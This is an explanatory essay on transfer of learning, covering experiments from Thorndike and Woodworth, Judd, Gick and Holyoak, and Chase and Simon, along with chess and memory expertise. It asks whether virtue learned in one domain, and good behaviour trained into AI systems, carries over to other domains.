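# Far Transfer of Learning and the Idea That Virtue Is a Skill

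## What transfer of learning is and why it bears on virtue

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on how well someone performs another. Suppose a bookkeeper becomes scrupulously honest at work over ten years in a strict firm. She enters every payment, reports her own mistakes and refuses to backdate an invoice when a client presses her. Should we expect her to be as honest with her husband about money, or on her own tax return? That depends on whether what she learned at the firm carries over to places without its rules and auditors. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since the nineteenth century, mostly with mental tests and school subjects.

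Perkins and Salomon (1992) give some everyday cases of transfer in *Transfer of Learning*. Learning to drive a car helps a person learn to drive a truck, and a child who learns to get along with brothers and sisters may later get along better with other people. They point out that no sharp line separates transfer from ordinary learning, because anyone who shows what she has learned does so later and in at least slightly different surroundings. The term becomes useful when the gain appears somewhere that ordinary learning would not guarantee. A student who gets the grammar right on an English test shows ordinary learning, and she shows transfer if her everyday speech also improves.

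### Near, far and negative transfer

Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the one practised, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car whose engine resembles the old ones. Far transfer is transfer to a task or setting that shares little with the one practised. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the centre of the board to politics or investment. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala give the example of studying algebra, which aims at near transfer if the goal is to get better at geometry and at far transfer if the goal is to get better at Chinese.

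The bookkeeper's honesty would be near transfer if she kept it up at a new employer, and farther transfer if it showed in her marriage. Honesty on her tax return is harder to place, because the return involves the same receipts and sums as her job, but the money is her own and no colleague is watching. Perkins and Salomon concede that "near" and "far" are intuitive notions without a strict measure of closeness. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blame this looseness for a century of argument without much progress, since researchers who disagreed about far transfer were often comparing different things. They break distance into nine dimensions. Some concern what a person learned, and others concern the change of setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the task, the people present, and the form in which the task arrives.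 On these dimensions, the tax return is close to the bookkeeper's job in knowledge but distant from it in purpose and in the people present.

Gobet and Sala think few cases are ambiguous. They say everybody agrees that an IQ test taken after practice on a memory exercise tests far transfer. That seems right for mental tests, but it is less obvious for honesty, where a change in the people one is with might matter more than a change of subject matter.

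Learning one thing can also make people worse at another. This is called negative transfer, and it happens, for example, when people who take up a foreign language carry over the word order and sounds of their own. Perkins and Salomon regard it as a minor problem, which learners mostly correct as they gain experience in the new field. A moral example might be a negotiator who has practised hiding what he wants and goes on doing so with his friends.

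### Domains, skills and virtues

A domain is a field of activity with its own materials, problems and standards, such as chess, surgery or family life. A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of thing well, such as stitching a wound. Expertise is reliably superior performance in a domain, gained through long practice. A surgeon has expertise if her patients consistently do better than those of her colleagues, which thirty years at the hospital does not guarantee.

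A virtue is a stable, good character trait that disposes a person to act, feel and judge well in some respect. Honesty, courage and generosity are the usual examples. An honest person tells the truth even when a lie would benefit her, because she cares about the truth and not only because she fears being caught.

In ordinary speech, calling someone a skilled surgeon implies nothing about how well she plays chess, but calling someone honest would mislead the listener if we meant only that she is honest at the office. Many philosophers nevertheless hold a skill model of virtue, on which virtues are practical skills, or at least resemble them in structure and in how people acquire them.

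### How to test for transfer

The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth described the basic procedure in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). The experimenter measures people on task B, trains them on task A until they improve, and then measures them on B again. They wrote that the change on B shows the influence of the training, provided that nothing else affected the tests.

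That condition is hard to meet because people do better on a second test anyway. Psychologists usually report such gains as effect sizes (d or g). An effect size is the difference between two averages, typically those of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a difference of three points.

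Earlier meta-analyses found that simply retaking a test of mental ability raises scores by 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, according to *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018). People may be less anxious the second time, know better what the task demands, or have picked up tricks that work only on that test. There is better evidence for these explanations than for growth in the ability itself. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 122 studies covering 153,185 people and found no further gains after the third test. Changing the questions only partly reduces these gains. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 when people retake the identical test, and of 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version.

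An experiment on transfer therefore needs a control group of people who take both tests without the training. Experimenters assign people to the groups at random so that the groups do not differ systematically at the start. In an invented example, three groups take a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 10 points. For the next month, one group practises memory exercises, a second does nothing, and a third solves crosswords that the experimenters present as equally good for the mind. Then everyone takes the reasoning test again.

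| Group (invented figures) | First test | Second test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory exercises | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Nothing | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Crosswords | 50 | 55 | 5 |

The 6-point gain in the top row, an effect size of 0.6, overstates the benefit of the memory exercises. The people who did nothing gained 3 points just from taking the test twice, so the advantage over them was only 3 points, or 0.3. The advantage over the crossword group was 1 point, or 0.1, and in small groups a difference of that size could easily be luck.

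The crossword solvers are an active control group, which does a different but equally engaging activity so that its members expect as much improvement and receive as much attention as the trained group. The people who did nothing are a passive control group. In this invented example, the 2-point difference between the two control groups comes from hoping to improve, trying harder and having experimenters take an interest.

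Such effects also occur in real studies. George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects* describes how Foroughi and his team recruited students with two flyers. One promised "brain training & cognitive enhancement", while the other mentioned only course credit. The team kept the session to an hour, too short for extensive training to explain any gain, and concluded that expectation may explain some of the good results of brain-training programmes. Gobet and Sala estimate that placebo effects in working-memory training (practice at holding and updating information in mind) reach at most 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations on far-transfer tests. They found none in video-game training.

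A weak control activity can make a programme look better than it is. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large gains in nearly all of its studies of one memory-training programme for older adults. Gobet and Sala attribute this to the control groups, who often filled in biographical questionnaires. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found small near transfer and no far transfer. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* argues that even when the control group is kept busy, a comparison supports a causal claim only if both groups expect to improve by the same amount, and that almost no studies of psychological interventions ensure this.

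Some researchers dispute how much the choice of control group matters. Au and colleagues pooled many such studies in 2020 and found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls, according to Gobet and Sala, who object that the analysis mixed near with far transfer and combined meta-analyses that drew on the same underlying studies. A demanding control activity may also train the ability in question and so hide a real effect. For this reason, *Computer-Based Cognitive Training for Executive Functions after Stroke* recommends that trials include both kinds of control. In the trial in *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, participants practised a working-memory task over six sessions, while one control group solved crosswords and another had no contact with the experimenters. Practice clearly improved performance on the task itself, but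 the researchers found no transfer to visual search, to a test of suppressing reflexive eye movements or to a standard reasoning test.

Correlational evidence is easier to gather, but weaker. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together across people. Near 1, people who score high on one measure also score high on the other, and near 0, a score on one doesn't help predict the other. Thorndike and Woodworth saw that a positive correlation cannot establish transfer, because people may be born with a capacity for both tasks. They took a lack of correlation as evidence against transfer, which is reasonable if the people in the sample differ in how much they have practised.

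Likewise, if bookkeepers who are honest at work also tend to be honest on their tax returns, their jobs may not be the reason. Their parents may have taught them to be honest in both before they started work. To show transfer, someone would have to measure people's honesty on their tax returns, train them to be honest at work, measure their honesty on their returns again, and compare the change with that of people who had no such training.

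### What was at stake in 1900

Much of the traditional curriculum was based on an expectation of far transfer. According to the doctrine of formal discipline, the mind has general powers, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and exercise strengthens each of them for every later use. On this view, Latin and geometry were worth years of a pupil's time even if the pupil never read Latin or proved a theorem again.

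The faculty of Yale College gave a well-known statement of this outlook in 1828, after the college's governing body asked whether to drop the "dead languages" from the course. They replied that education has two aims, "the discipline and the furniture of the mind", and that discipline was perhaps the more important. They compared the mental faculties to the body, which needs a variety of exercises, and so doubted that languages alone or mathematics alone could develop the mind in its proper proportions. In their view, mathematics taught demonstrative reasoning and ancient literature supplied models of taste.

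When the philosopher John Dewey described the doctrine in *Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), he listed willing and feeling among the powers in question, alongside perceiving, recalling and thinking. If the will is such a power, then any hard lesson might strengthen it, and a boy who has forced himself through Latin verbs should find it easier to keep a promise.

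Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments were evidence against the general powers. They concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements, that is, common components. They meant this claim to apply widely, and the opening page of their first paper includes spelling, multiplication, "morality" and "chess playing" among its examples of mental functions. But their experiments dealt with judging sizes, spotting words and letters, and memorising. They did not test chess or morality, so their work provides no evidence about morality.

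If practice mostly improves the thing practised, and virtue is a skill, does goodness learned in one part of life stay there? And should people who train AI systems to behave well on some kinds of tasks expect them to behave well on other kinds too?

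## What carries over from one task to another

To predict whether the bookkeeper's honesty will carry over to her tax return, we would need to know what she learned at the firm. She may have learned specific habits, such as entering every payment on the day it arrives. She may have learned the principle that people who rely on your figures deserve true ones. Or she may hold that principle but never notice that it applies at home. Psychologists have proposed each of these possibilities as an account of ordinary skills, and a well-known experiment supports each one.

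### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth worked out their theory largely from judgments of size. They asked people to estimate the area of each of about 125 pieces of paper in square centimetres, with only a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimetres as a guide. Thirteen of the pieces were rectangles of nearly the same proportions, and 27 others were triangles, circles and irregular figures in the same range of sizes. Each person then trained on rectangles for one to two thousand trials, guessing the area, looking up the true figure and writing down the error each time. Afterwards everyone judged the original pieces again without looking anything up.

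By the end of training, the average error was between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres on the practice rectangles, but still between 5 and 21 on the triangles, circles and irregular figures. The table gives each person's average error on the second test as a percentage of their error on the first, so a figure above 100 means the person got worse.

| Person | Rectangles like those practised | Other shapes |
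|---|---|---|
| T. | 67 | 70 |
| Be. | 29 | 19 |
| Br. | 61 | 83 |
| J. W. | 111 | 175 |
| W. | about 26 | 118 |
| E. B. | 42 | 75 |

Five of the six people did relatively better on the familiar shape, and two judged the other shapes worse than before practising. The exception, Be., had noticed a tendency to guess too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which worked as well for a circle as for a rectangle. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice, in which case even less of it was transfer.

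Thorndike and Woodworth found that a person's accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on a rectangle of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 on one of 42. Because that comparison rests on ten guesses at each size, they calculated the odds that such differences were accidental, and ruled out chance in four of the six series they examined. They concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

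In the last of their three papers, Thorndike and Woodworth tested a task closer to schoolwork. Five people practised marking every word that contained both *e* and *s* on the pages of a book until they had improved considerably. Before and after this training, they marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of 500 capitals. Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. They needed 5 to 14 per cent less time the second time but also overlooked more words, so they showed no clear gain. The trained people's accuracy rose most on two pairs that each included a practised letter. The share of the right words that they marked went up by 19 per cent for *s* and *p* and by 13 per cent for *e* and *r*.

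One subject, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and W.'s time fell from 617 seconds to 431 and errors from 22 to 11. When W. then marked other parts of speech, the time hardly changed and errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking any single record too seriously, since the pages varied in difficulty, and they called their own experiments rough.

In his textbook *Educational Psychology* (1903), Thorndike explained that two tasks share an element if they involve a mental process with the same activity of brain cells behind it. Practice in addition improves multiplication because adding is part of multiplying, and because both need some of the same eye movements. He also counted general principles and ideas about aims and methods as elements, which makes the theory broader than the experiments with paper shapes might suggest. In the same book he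 remarked, as a common observation and without an experiment, that football never adds as much to a boy's moral courage as to his courage in the game.

Nobody in 1903 could look at brain cells to see which ones two tasks shared, and Thorndike admitted that it was often impossible to tell exactly which features of two abilities were identical. The theory therefore risks being circular. If the only evidence for a common element is the transfer it is meant to explain, a psychologist can infer one whenever transfer occurs and deny one whenever it doesn't, so no result can count against the theory.

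One way to test which element carries over is to name it in advance and train it by itself. Norcross did this with an adding machine in *Experiments on the Transfer of Training*. People who practise on the machine with the right hand also get faster with the left, and Norcross suspected that they were mainly getting better at reading the numbers. Six people entered numbers with the right hand, usually for nine or ten one-hour sessions. Their times fell by an average of 33 per cent with that hand and 28 per cent with the unpractised left hand. Six others sat beside an operator, read the numbers along with them and looked out for errors. When these observers returned to the machine, their left-hand times had fallen by 27 per cent. Reading may not account for all of their improvement, because they had also watched which keys the operator pressed, and everyone had used the machine once before.

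Mark Singley and John Anderson made this kind of test systematic in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They described a skill as a set of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. For example, one rule for using a text editor might be to press the delete-word key if you want to delete a word and the cursor is at its start. The researcher lists the rules a person needs for editor A and for editor B, then counts how many appear on both lists. Suppose B requires 50 rules and someone who knows A already has 30 of them. She has 20 left to learn, so she should save about 60 per cent of a beginner's effort if the rules are equally hard to learn.

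Singley and Anderson taught people several text editors one after another and found that the number of shared rules predicted how much time they saved on the later ones. People saved a lot of time even when the editors looked quite different on the screen, as long as the underlying steps were the same. The shared rules are counted before the test, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong. But the count depends on how finely the researcher divides up the skill, and text editing is unusually easy to write down as rules. It is hard to see what the corresponding list would be for honesty, although Hartshorne and May, who tested American schoolchildren for cheating in the 1920s, explained their results by identical elements.

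Elements common to two tasks can also make the second one harder. Charles Osgood reviewed the evidence in 1949, much of it from experiments in which people memorised pairs of nonsense syllables. Someone who has learned to answer "req" with "kiv" finds it easier to learn "reb" with "kiv", but harder to learn "req" with "vor", because the old answer gets in the way. This may be why the negotiator is evasive with his friends. They ask him what he wants, the same question he has practised dodging at work.

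Thorndike later tested his theory in schools. In a study published in 1924, he gave more than 8,000 high-school pupils tests of general thinking ability a year apart and compared the gains of pupils who had taken different subjects. He and his colleagues then repeated the study with about 5,000 more. Averaged over both rounds, their estimate of what a subject added to the test score ranged from 3 points for algebra, geometry and trigonometry to −0.5 for dramatic art. The estimate for Latin and French was 0.8, the same as for physical training. The pupils who scored highest at the start also gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike thought this explained the reputation of Latin and Greek, which seemed to make good thinkers because good thinkers had once studied them.

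The pupils were not randomly assigned to subjects, so small differences between subjects mean little. If the tests contained sums, mathematics' lead may also be near transfer. But with so many pupils, a large general benefit from Latin should have shown up, and none did. According to Time's *Big Chief's GG*, Thorndike's findings hastened the removal of Latin and Greek from the curriculum.

### General principles

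The psychologist Charles Judd thought Thorndike had underrated understanding. Judd believed that people can apply a lesson to a new situation when they have grasped it in general terms, and that the subject they study matters less than whether the teacher gets them to generalise.

His best-known evidence, published in 1908, came from boys in the fifth and sixth grades who threw small darts at a target under water. Refraction, the bending of light as it passes from water into air, makes the target appear to be somewhere it isn't. One group heard a full explanation of this and the other heard none. With the target under 12 inches of water, the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys first had to learn to throw the dart. When the experimenters reduced the water to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

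Judd did not report how many boys took part, exactly what they were told about refraction, or any of their scores, but psychologists cited the experiment widely. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder published a new version of it. They first tried darts, which bounced off the water and were hard to aim, so they switched to an air gun. Ninety eighth-grade boys, in three groups of 30, shot at a target under 6 inches of water until they could hit it three times in a row, and then did the same at 2 inches. A boy of average height who aimed at the spot where he saw the bull's-eye would miss by about 3 inches at the 6-inch depth and by 1 inch at the 2-inch depth, so a boy who kept his old correction after the change would miss again.

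One group was given no explanation. A second read a short account of refraction with a diagram, and a third read the same account plus one sentence saying that the deeper the water, the farther the object lies from its image.

| Group | Average shots needed at 6 inches | Average shots needed at 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Explanation plus sentence on depth | 7.7 | 4.6 |

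Boys who read the fullest explanation needed 1.4 fewer shots at each depth than boys who read none. The effect size is about 0.6 at 2 inches, which is unlikely to be luck, and about 0.3 at 6 inches, which could be. Hendrickson and Schroeder took the results as support for Judd, and the results do suggest that knowing the principle helps. But the boys who read nothing also improved by 3 shots from the first depth to the second, as much as the others. Judd had described untaught boys who were confused when the depth changed, but the untaught boys here were not. Many boys in every group worked out for themselves where to aim, and said things like "I see the catch".

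Better support for Judd came from M. C. Barlow, who in the 1930s tested whether pupils could state the lesson of a fable. Between two such tests, 38 pupils had twelve 20-minute lessons on analogies, on moving between concrete cases and general statements, and on analysing what they read. Their average rose from 3.3 correct answers to 5.4, while the average for 38 pupils who didn't have the lessons stayed at about 3.1. When Barlow retested some of each group a year later, the trained pupils averaged 5.7 and the untrained pupils 5.8. The lessons had apparently brought forward an improvement that the untrained pupils made anyway as they grew older.

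Thorndike and Judd disagreed less than their followers sometimes thought. Thorndike allowed that a principle could be an element shared by two tasks, and a boy who thinks "deeper water, bigger correction" at both depths uses the same principle twice. Researchers still disagree about how often people form such principles from ordinary practice, and whether they think of them at the right moment.

### Noticing that an old solution applies

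Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, separated having a solution from thinking to use it. They used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor must use rays to save a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

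Before seeing this problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together. The story has nothing to do with medicine, but the same approach solves the medical problem. The figures below come from three separate experiments, some of them very small.

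| What students had before the tumour problem | Number of students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| Fortress story alone, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Fortress story among two unrelated stories, with a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |

Students who got the hint were told only that something they had read might be useful, not how the story resembled the problem, but for most of them that was enough to solve it. Forgetting cannot explain why students did worse without the hint. In the experiment with three stories, students had to write each story out from memory, and those who got no hint remembered the fortress story as well as those who did. Two of the three students who found the answer without a hint said they had not thought of using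 the stories.

How closely the problems matched also mattered. In another version of the story, the general divides his troops to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The manoeuvre is the same, but it solves a different problem. Only 49 per cent of students who read this version found the solution to the tumour problem, even with a hint.

Holyoak and Koh (1987) summarised this work in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, putting the typical success rates at about 10 per cent with no story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and 75 per cent after a hint. *Transfer*, a review for life sciences instructors, describes a similar problem in the classroom, where students who have learned a concept fail to recognise it in a new context.

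*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested ways of teaching a solution so that people would be more likely to notice where it fits. Asking students to summarise a single story did not help much, and neither did adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. Comparing two stories worked better. Some students read about the general and about firefighters who put out a blaze by converging on it from several sides, and then wrote down how the stories were alike. They solved the tumour problem more often, both before and after a hint, than students who had compared one such story with an unrelated one.

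Gick and Holyoak propose that comparing the stories leads people to form a schema, an outline of the problem and its solution without details such as the soldiers or the fire. Students who described the common pattern well were also the most likely to solve the new problem. Those students may have been better at such puzzles, but that would not explain why the groups differed. A more serious limitation is that students got the problem immediately after the stories. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) observe that people rarely make such connections on their own when the two problems come from different fields and look different.

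When two problems look alike, people can still apply the solution of one to the other after a few days' delay. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook discussed the tumour problem and who had covered it in class three to seven days earlier. The students were asked how to use a laser to repair the broken filament in a sealed light bulb, when a beam strong enough to fuse the filament would shatter the glass. Without any hint, 81 per cent proposed aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10 per cent of ten students whose textbooks left out the tumour problem. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. In a second experiment, resemblances with no bearing on the solution affected whether people thought of the earlier problem. Once someone had pointed out the earlier problem, the underlying structure mattered more.

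In these experiments people often had the knowledge they needed and did not use it. The same could happen with honesty. The bookkeeper might believe that it is wrong to hide a cost from someone who relies on her figures, yet not think of that principle when she keeps quiet to her husband about an expensive coat, because the conversation involves no figures and nobody has asked for an account. If so, more training at the firm would do little to make her honest with her husband, but a friend's remark pointing out the connection might help a good deal. This is only an analogy, since she has a reason to avoid seeing the connection and nobody in the tumour experiments did.

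### Nine kinds of distance

The laser and fortress examples both count as transfer, but they differ in how far they are from the tumour problem. The taxonomy in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* was meant to make such differences explicit. Three of its nine dimensions concern content, meaning what a person learned and how they must use it in the test, and the other six concern context. Global Cognition illustrates some of these context dimensions with school examples. A pupil might learn to think critically in a literature essay and then need the same skill in history, or study at home and take the test in a classroom.

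In an invented example, ten-year-olds have a weekly chess lesson at school for a year. Two weeks after the last lesson, they take a written mathematics test in their usual classroom. Trials of chess lessons often measure this kind of outcome.

| Dimension | What it covers | From chess to the mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Whether people learned a fixed procedure or something more general | Mostly procedures, such as forcing checkmate with a rook; perhaps also a habit of checking a move before making it |
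| Performance change | Whether the test looks for speed, accuracy or a different approach | Accuracy, so a child who plans more carefully but scores the same shows no transfer |
| Memory demands | Whether people must recall and select what to use, or only carry it out | High, because nobody tells the children that chess might help |
| Knowledge domain | How different the subjects are | Far: positions on a board and fractions |
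| Physical context | Where learning and test take place | Near: the same school |
| Temporal context | How much time passes | Fairly near: two weeks |
| Functional context | What the activity is for | Far: a game and a graded test |
| Social context | Whether people work alone or with others | Some distance: against an opponent, then alone |
| Modality | The form of the task | Some distance: moving pieces, then writing |

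The case is far transfer in some respects and near transfer in others, and a teacher could bring it somewhat nearer. If she told the class before the test to check each answer as they would check a move, the memory demands would drop sharply. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a hint of this kind in their experiments and gave others none. Other differences between learning a task and performing it are harder to remove. In a chapter on training, the National Academies mention stress, noise and unwritten rules among the ways the two settings can differ.

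Because the dimensions vary separately, Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to look for one effect size for far transfer. They consider the evidence for transfer substantial under some conditions, but say that nobody has tested the critical conditions for many of the most important questions. One weakness of the taxonomy is that it has no common unit, so it can't be used to decide whether a change of subject outweighs a change of social setting, or whether two small differences amount to a large one. These are the most important questions about the bookkeeper's tax return, which is near her job on some dimensions and far from it on others.

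### Is transfer rare?

The intelligence researcher Douglas Detterman wrote in a 1993 chapter, "The Case for the Prosecution", that "reviewers are in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs". He also thought that many of the reported successes were not really transfer, because the experimenters had told people to use what they had just learned or had hinted that they should. On this view, the 92 per cent in Gick and Holyoak's table shows that students can follow a suggestion, and the 20 per cent is the better measure of transfer. He advised teaching people exactly what you want them to know, in conditions close to those in which they will need it.

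Detterman's argument about hints works better against the expectation that far transfer will happen by itself than against the possibility of bringing it about. People left alone get no hints, and nobody will tell the bookkeeper to think of her office. But comparing two stories helped people before they were given any hint, and students who had read about the tumour in a textbook also succeeded before any hint.

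John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that the usual tests of transfer measure the wrong thing. In most experiments, people face a new problem alone, without books, someone to ask or a chance to try something and revise it. They called this sequestered problem solving. Outside the laboratory, people usually have all of these, and earlier learning may show in how well they learn the new task. Bransford and Schwartz proposed testing for this effect, which they called preparation for future learning.

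In one example, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups' plans were poor, so by the usual standard the college students' extra years of education had not transferred. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out. The children asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and what had caused the decline. The college students' questions are a better starting point, but the example does not show that they would have learned more, and they differed from the children in much besides schooling.

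An experiment that Schwartz and Bransford published in 1998 is stronger evidence. Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from psychology experiments, and others summarised a text on the same material. Both groups then heard the same lecture. The students who had worked with the data were later much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, who worked with the data twice but heard no lecture, did poorly. Looking for patterns was therefore of little use by itself, but it prepared students to learn from the lecture. A test given before the lecture would probably have missed this benefit.

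Thorndike and Woodworth had allowed for this possibility in 1901. They noted that their experiments measured ability on a single test, and that practice at one task might help people improve faster at another even if it gave them no advantage at the start.

A test in this spirit would follow the bookkeeper beyond her first month in a new role. Suppose she becomes treasurer of a small charity, where money arrives in cash and the other volunteers are her friends. She might begin by making the same compromises as anyone else, but still learn sooner than most people what honesty requires there. That kind of progress depends on feedback, such as an awkward question from a donor or an argument with a fellow volunteer. She might get no such feedback on her own tax return, where she could make the same dishonest claim for twenty years.

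## Why expertise stays within its field

A chess master who sees a position from a game for five seconds can rebuild most of it from memory. But when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and his colleagues put the pieces on random squares, masters remembered no more than weaker players did. Years of chess had taught the masters a large stock of patterns, which helped little where those patterns did not occur, so there is little reason to expect their skill to help with shopping lists or telephone numbers.

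### Patterns on the chessboard

Psychologists call such a pattern a chunk, a group of items that a person has learned to recognise and remember as a single unit. Most people can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind at once. If each item is a chunk of four or five chess pieces, a handful of chunks includes most of the pieces on the board.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to find out where one chunk ends and the next begins. A master, a strong club player and a beginner each looked for five seconds at positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and then set up what they remembered. Chase and Simon filmed them and timed the pauses between placements. They reasoned that players would place pieces from the same chunk in quick succession, so a pause of more than two seconds marked the start of a new chunk.

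| Player | Pieces placed correctly | Pieces in the first chunk | Number of chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Club player | about 8 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Beginner | about 4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |

On random boards, all three players placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had on real ones, and the master did no better than the others. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks on real boards were of three familiar kinds: pawn chains, the defensive formation around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Chase and Simon had expected his chunks to be larger than the beginner's, but not more numerous. To explain why he also had more of them, they suggested that he might group chunks into bigger structures or partly work out where pieces ought to stand.

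Chunks help a chess player because she has also learned what to do when one appears. A certain arrangement around the enemy king, for example, reminds her of an attack that has worked before. De Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but that the moves they consider are better. By the usual estimate, a master knows some 50,000 chunks. Hardly any of them would help her plan an investment, because they are arrangements of chess pieces. In Thorndike's terms, chess and investing share few elements.

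The bookkeeper from the earlier sections probably has chunks too. After ten years, she may spot a duplicated invoice at a glance and know at once whom to ask about it. That skill doesn't help her in a conversation with her husband about a coat, because nothing in it resembles a duplicated invoice.

Chase and Simon had tested only one player at each level, and their result for random boards turned out to be slightly overstated. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random positions for ten seconds or less. In 12 of them the strongest group remembered more than the weakest, but the difference was small. On real positions, a player typically remembers about five more pieces than someone rated 400 points lower on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results. On random positions,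 the same rating gap makes a difference of about one piece.

Gobet and Simon argue that even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will find more of them. Their computer model, which learned chunks from real games, showed the same effect. A later meta-analysis, *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended the finding beyond chess. Experts' small advantage on random material therefore supports the chunk theory. It would be harder to explain if experts relied only on understanding a position's overall meaning, since a random position has none.

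### Eighty digits and six letters

Researchers who study existing masters have to guess what those people were like before they took up the game. In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by paying Steve Faloon, a student with an average memory, to practise. Ericsson recalled in Nautilus that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find.

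An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. The next series was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. He began at about seven digits, which is normal, and on the fourth day he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his score jumped. Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so 893 became the age of a very old man, 89.3. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which Faloon co-wrote, gives his span as 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice.

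*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes two experiments that tested whether Faloon's recall depended on the running times. In the first, Chase and Ericsson gave him series designed to contain no running times. His average fell from about 16 digits to 13, and his first attempts in that session were almost back to his original level. A few days later they gave him series made up entirely of running times, and his average rose from about 15 to 19.5.

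Chase and Ericsson (1979) switched Faloon from digits to letters after three months of practice. His span dropped to about six consonants, and they reported "no transfer". He had been remembering digits as running times, which he could not do with letters. They concluded that his short-term memory had not grown. Even at the end, he never coded more than five digits as one group, and he remembered long series by arranging small groups into larger ones. They also taught the system to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of Faloon at the same stage.

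This evidence comes from one person and one kind of letter test, but it is unusually clear because Chase and Ericsson knew where Faloon started and what he had learned. It also includes an overlooked case of successful transfer, in which Faloon used his knowledge of athletics in a laboratory task that had nothing to do with running. He had that knowledge from the first day but did not apply it until the fifth, rather like the students who had read about the fortress but did not think of it when asked about the tumour.

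### Experts outside their own field

People who write about the limits of expertise often treat three separate findings as one. A surgeon may be no better than her neighbours at chess. She may operate less well than usual when the hospital replaces her instruments. She may even do worse with the new instruments than a trainee, because she keeps making the old movements out of habit. Any one of these could be true without the others. To establish all three, a researcher would have to compare surgeons with other people at chess, the surgeon with her own usual results, and the surgeon with the trainee.

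Radiologists are a good test of whether skill spreads to other fields because they spend their careers searching images for small, easily missed details. In *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, Nodine and Krupinski (1998) asked radiologists and laypeople to find hidden targets in two complicated pictures and tracked their eye movements. The targets were Waldo, the children's book character in a striped jersey, and the word "Nina". The radiologists were no more accurate than the laypeople, and on average they took longer to search the pictures and to first look at the target.

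*The Nature of Expertise in Radiology*, a handbook chapter, cites this experiment in support of a general rule that expert skills in one domain do not transfer to others. The rule may even hold within radiology, where skill in reading chest images does not automatically bring skill in reading mammograms. But a search for Waldo is narrow evidence for such a general rule. Radiologists find tumours largely by knowing what healthy tissue looks like and where tumours tend to appear, and that knowledge does not help them find Waldo on a crowded beach.

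Sahraian, Yousem and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Radiology Trainees' Perception Using Where's Waldo?*, looked for transfer in the opposite direction. Trainee radiologists read 50 chest X-rays, and then some of them practised on seven Waldo pictures over three weeks. When they all read the X-rays again, both groups were more accurate, but the Waldo group had improved no more than the control group. The Waldo group's reading time fell by more, though some of that may come from expectation or a wish to finish quickly, since the control group had no substitute activity.

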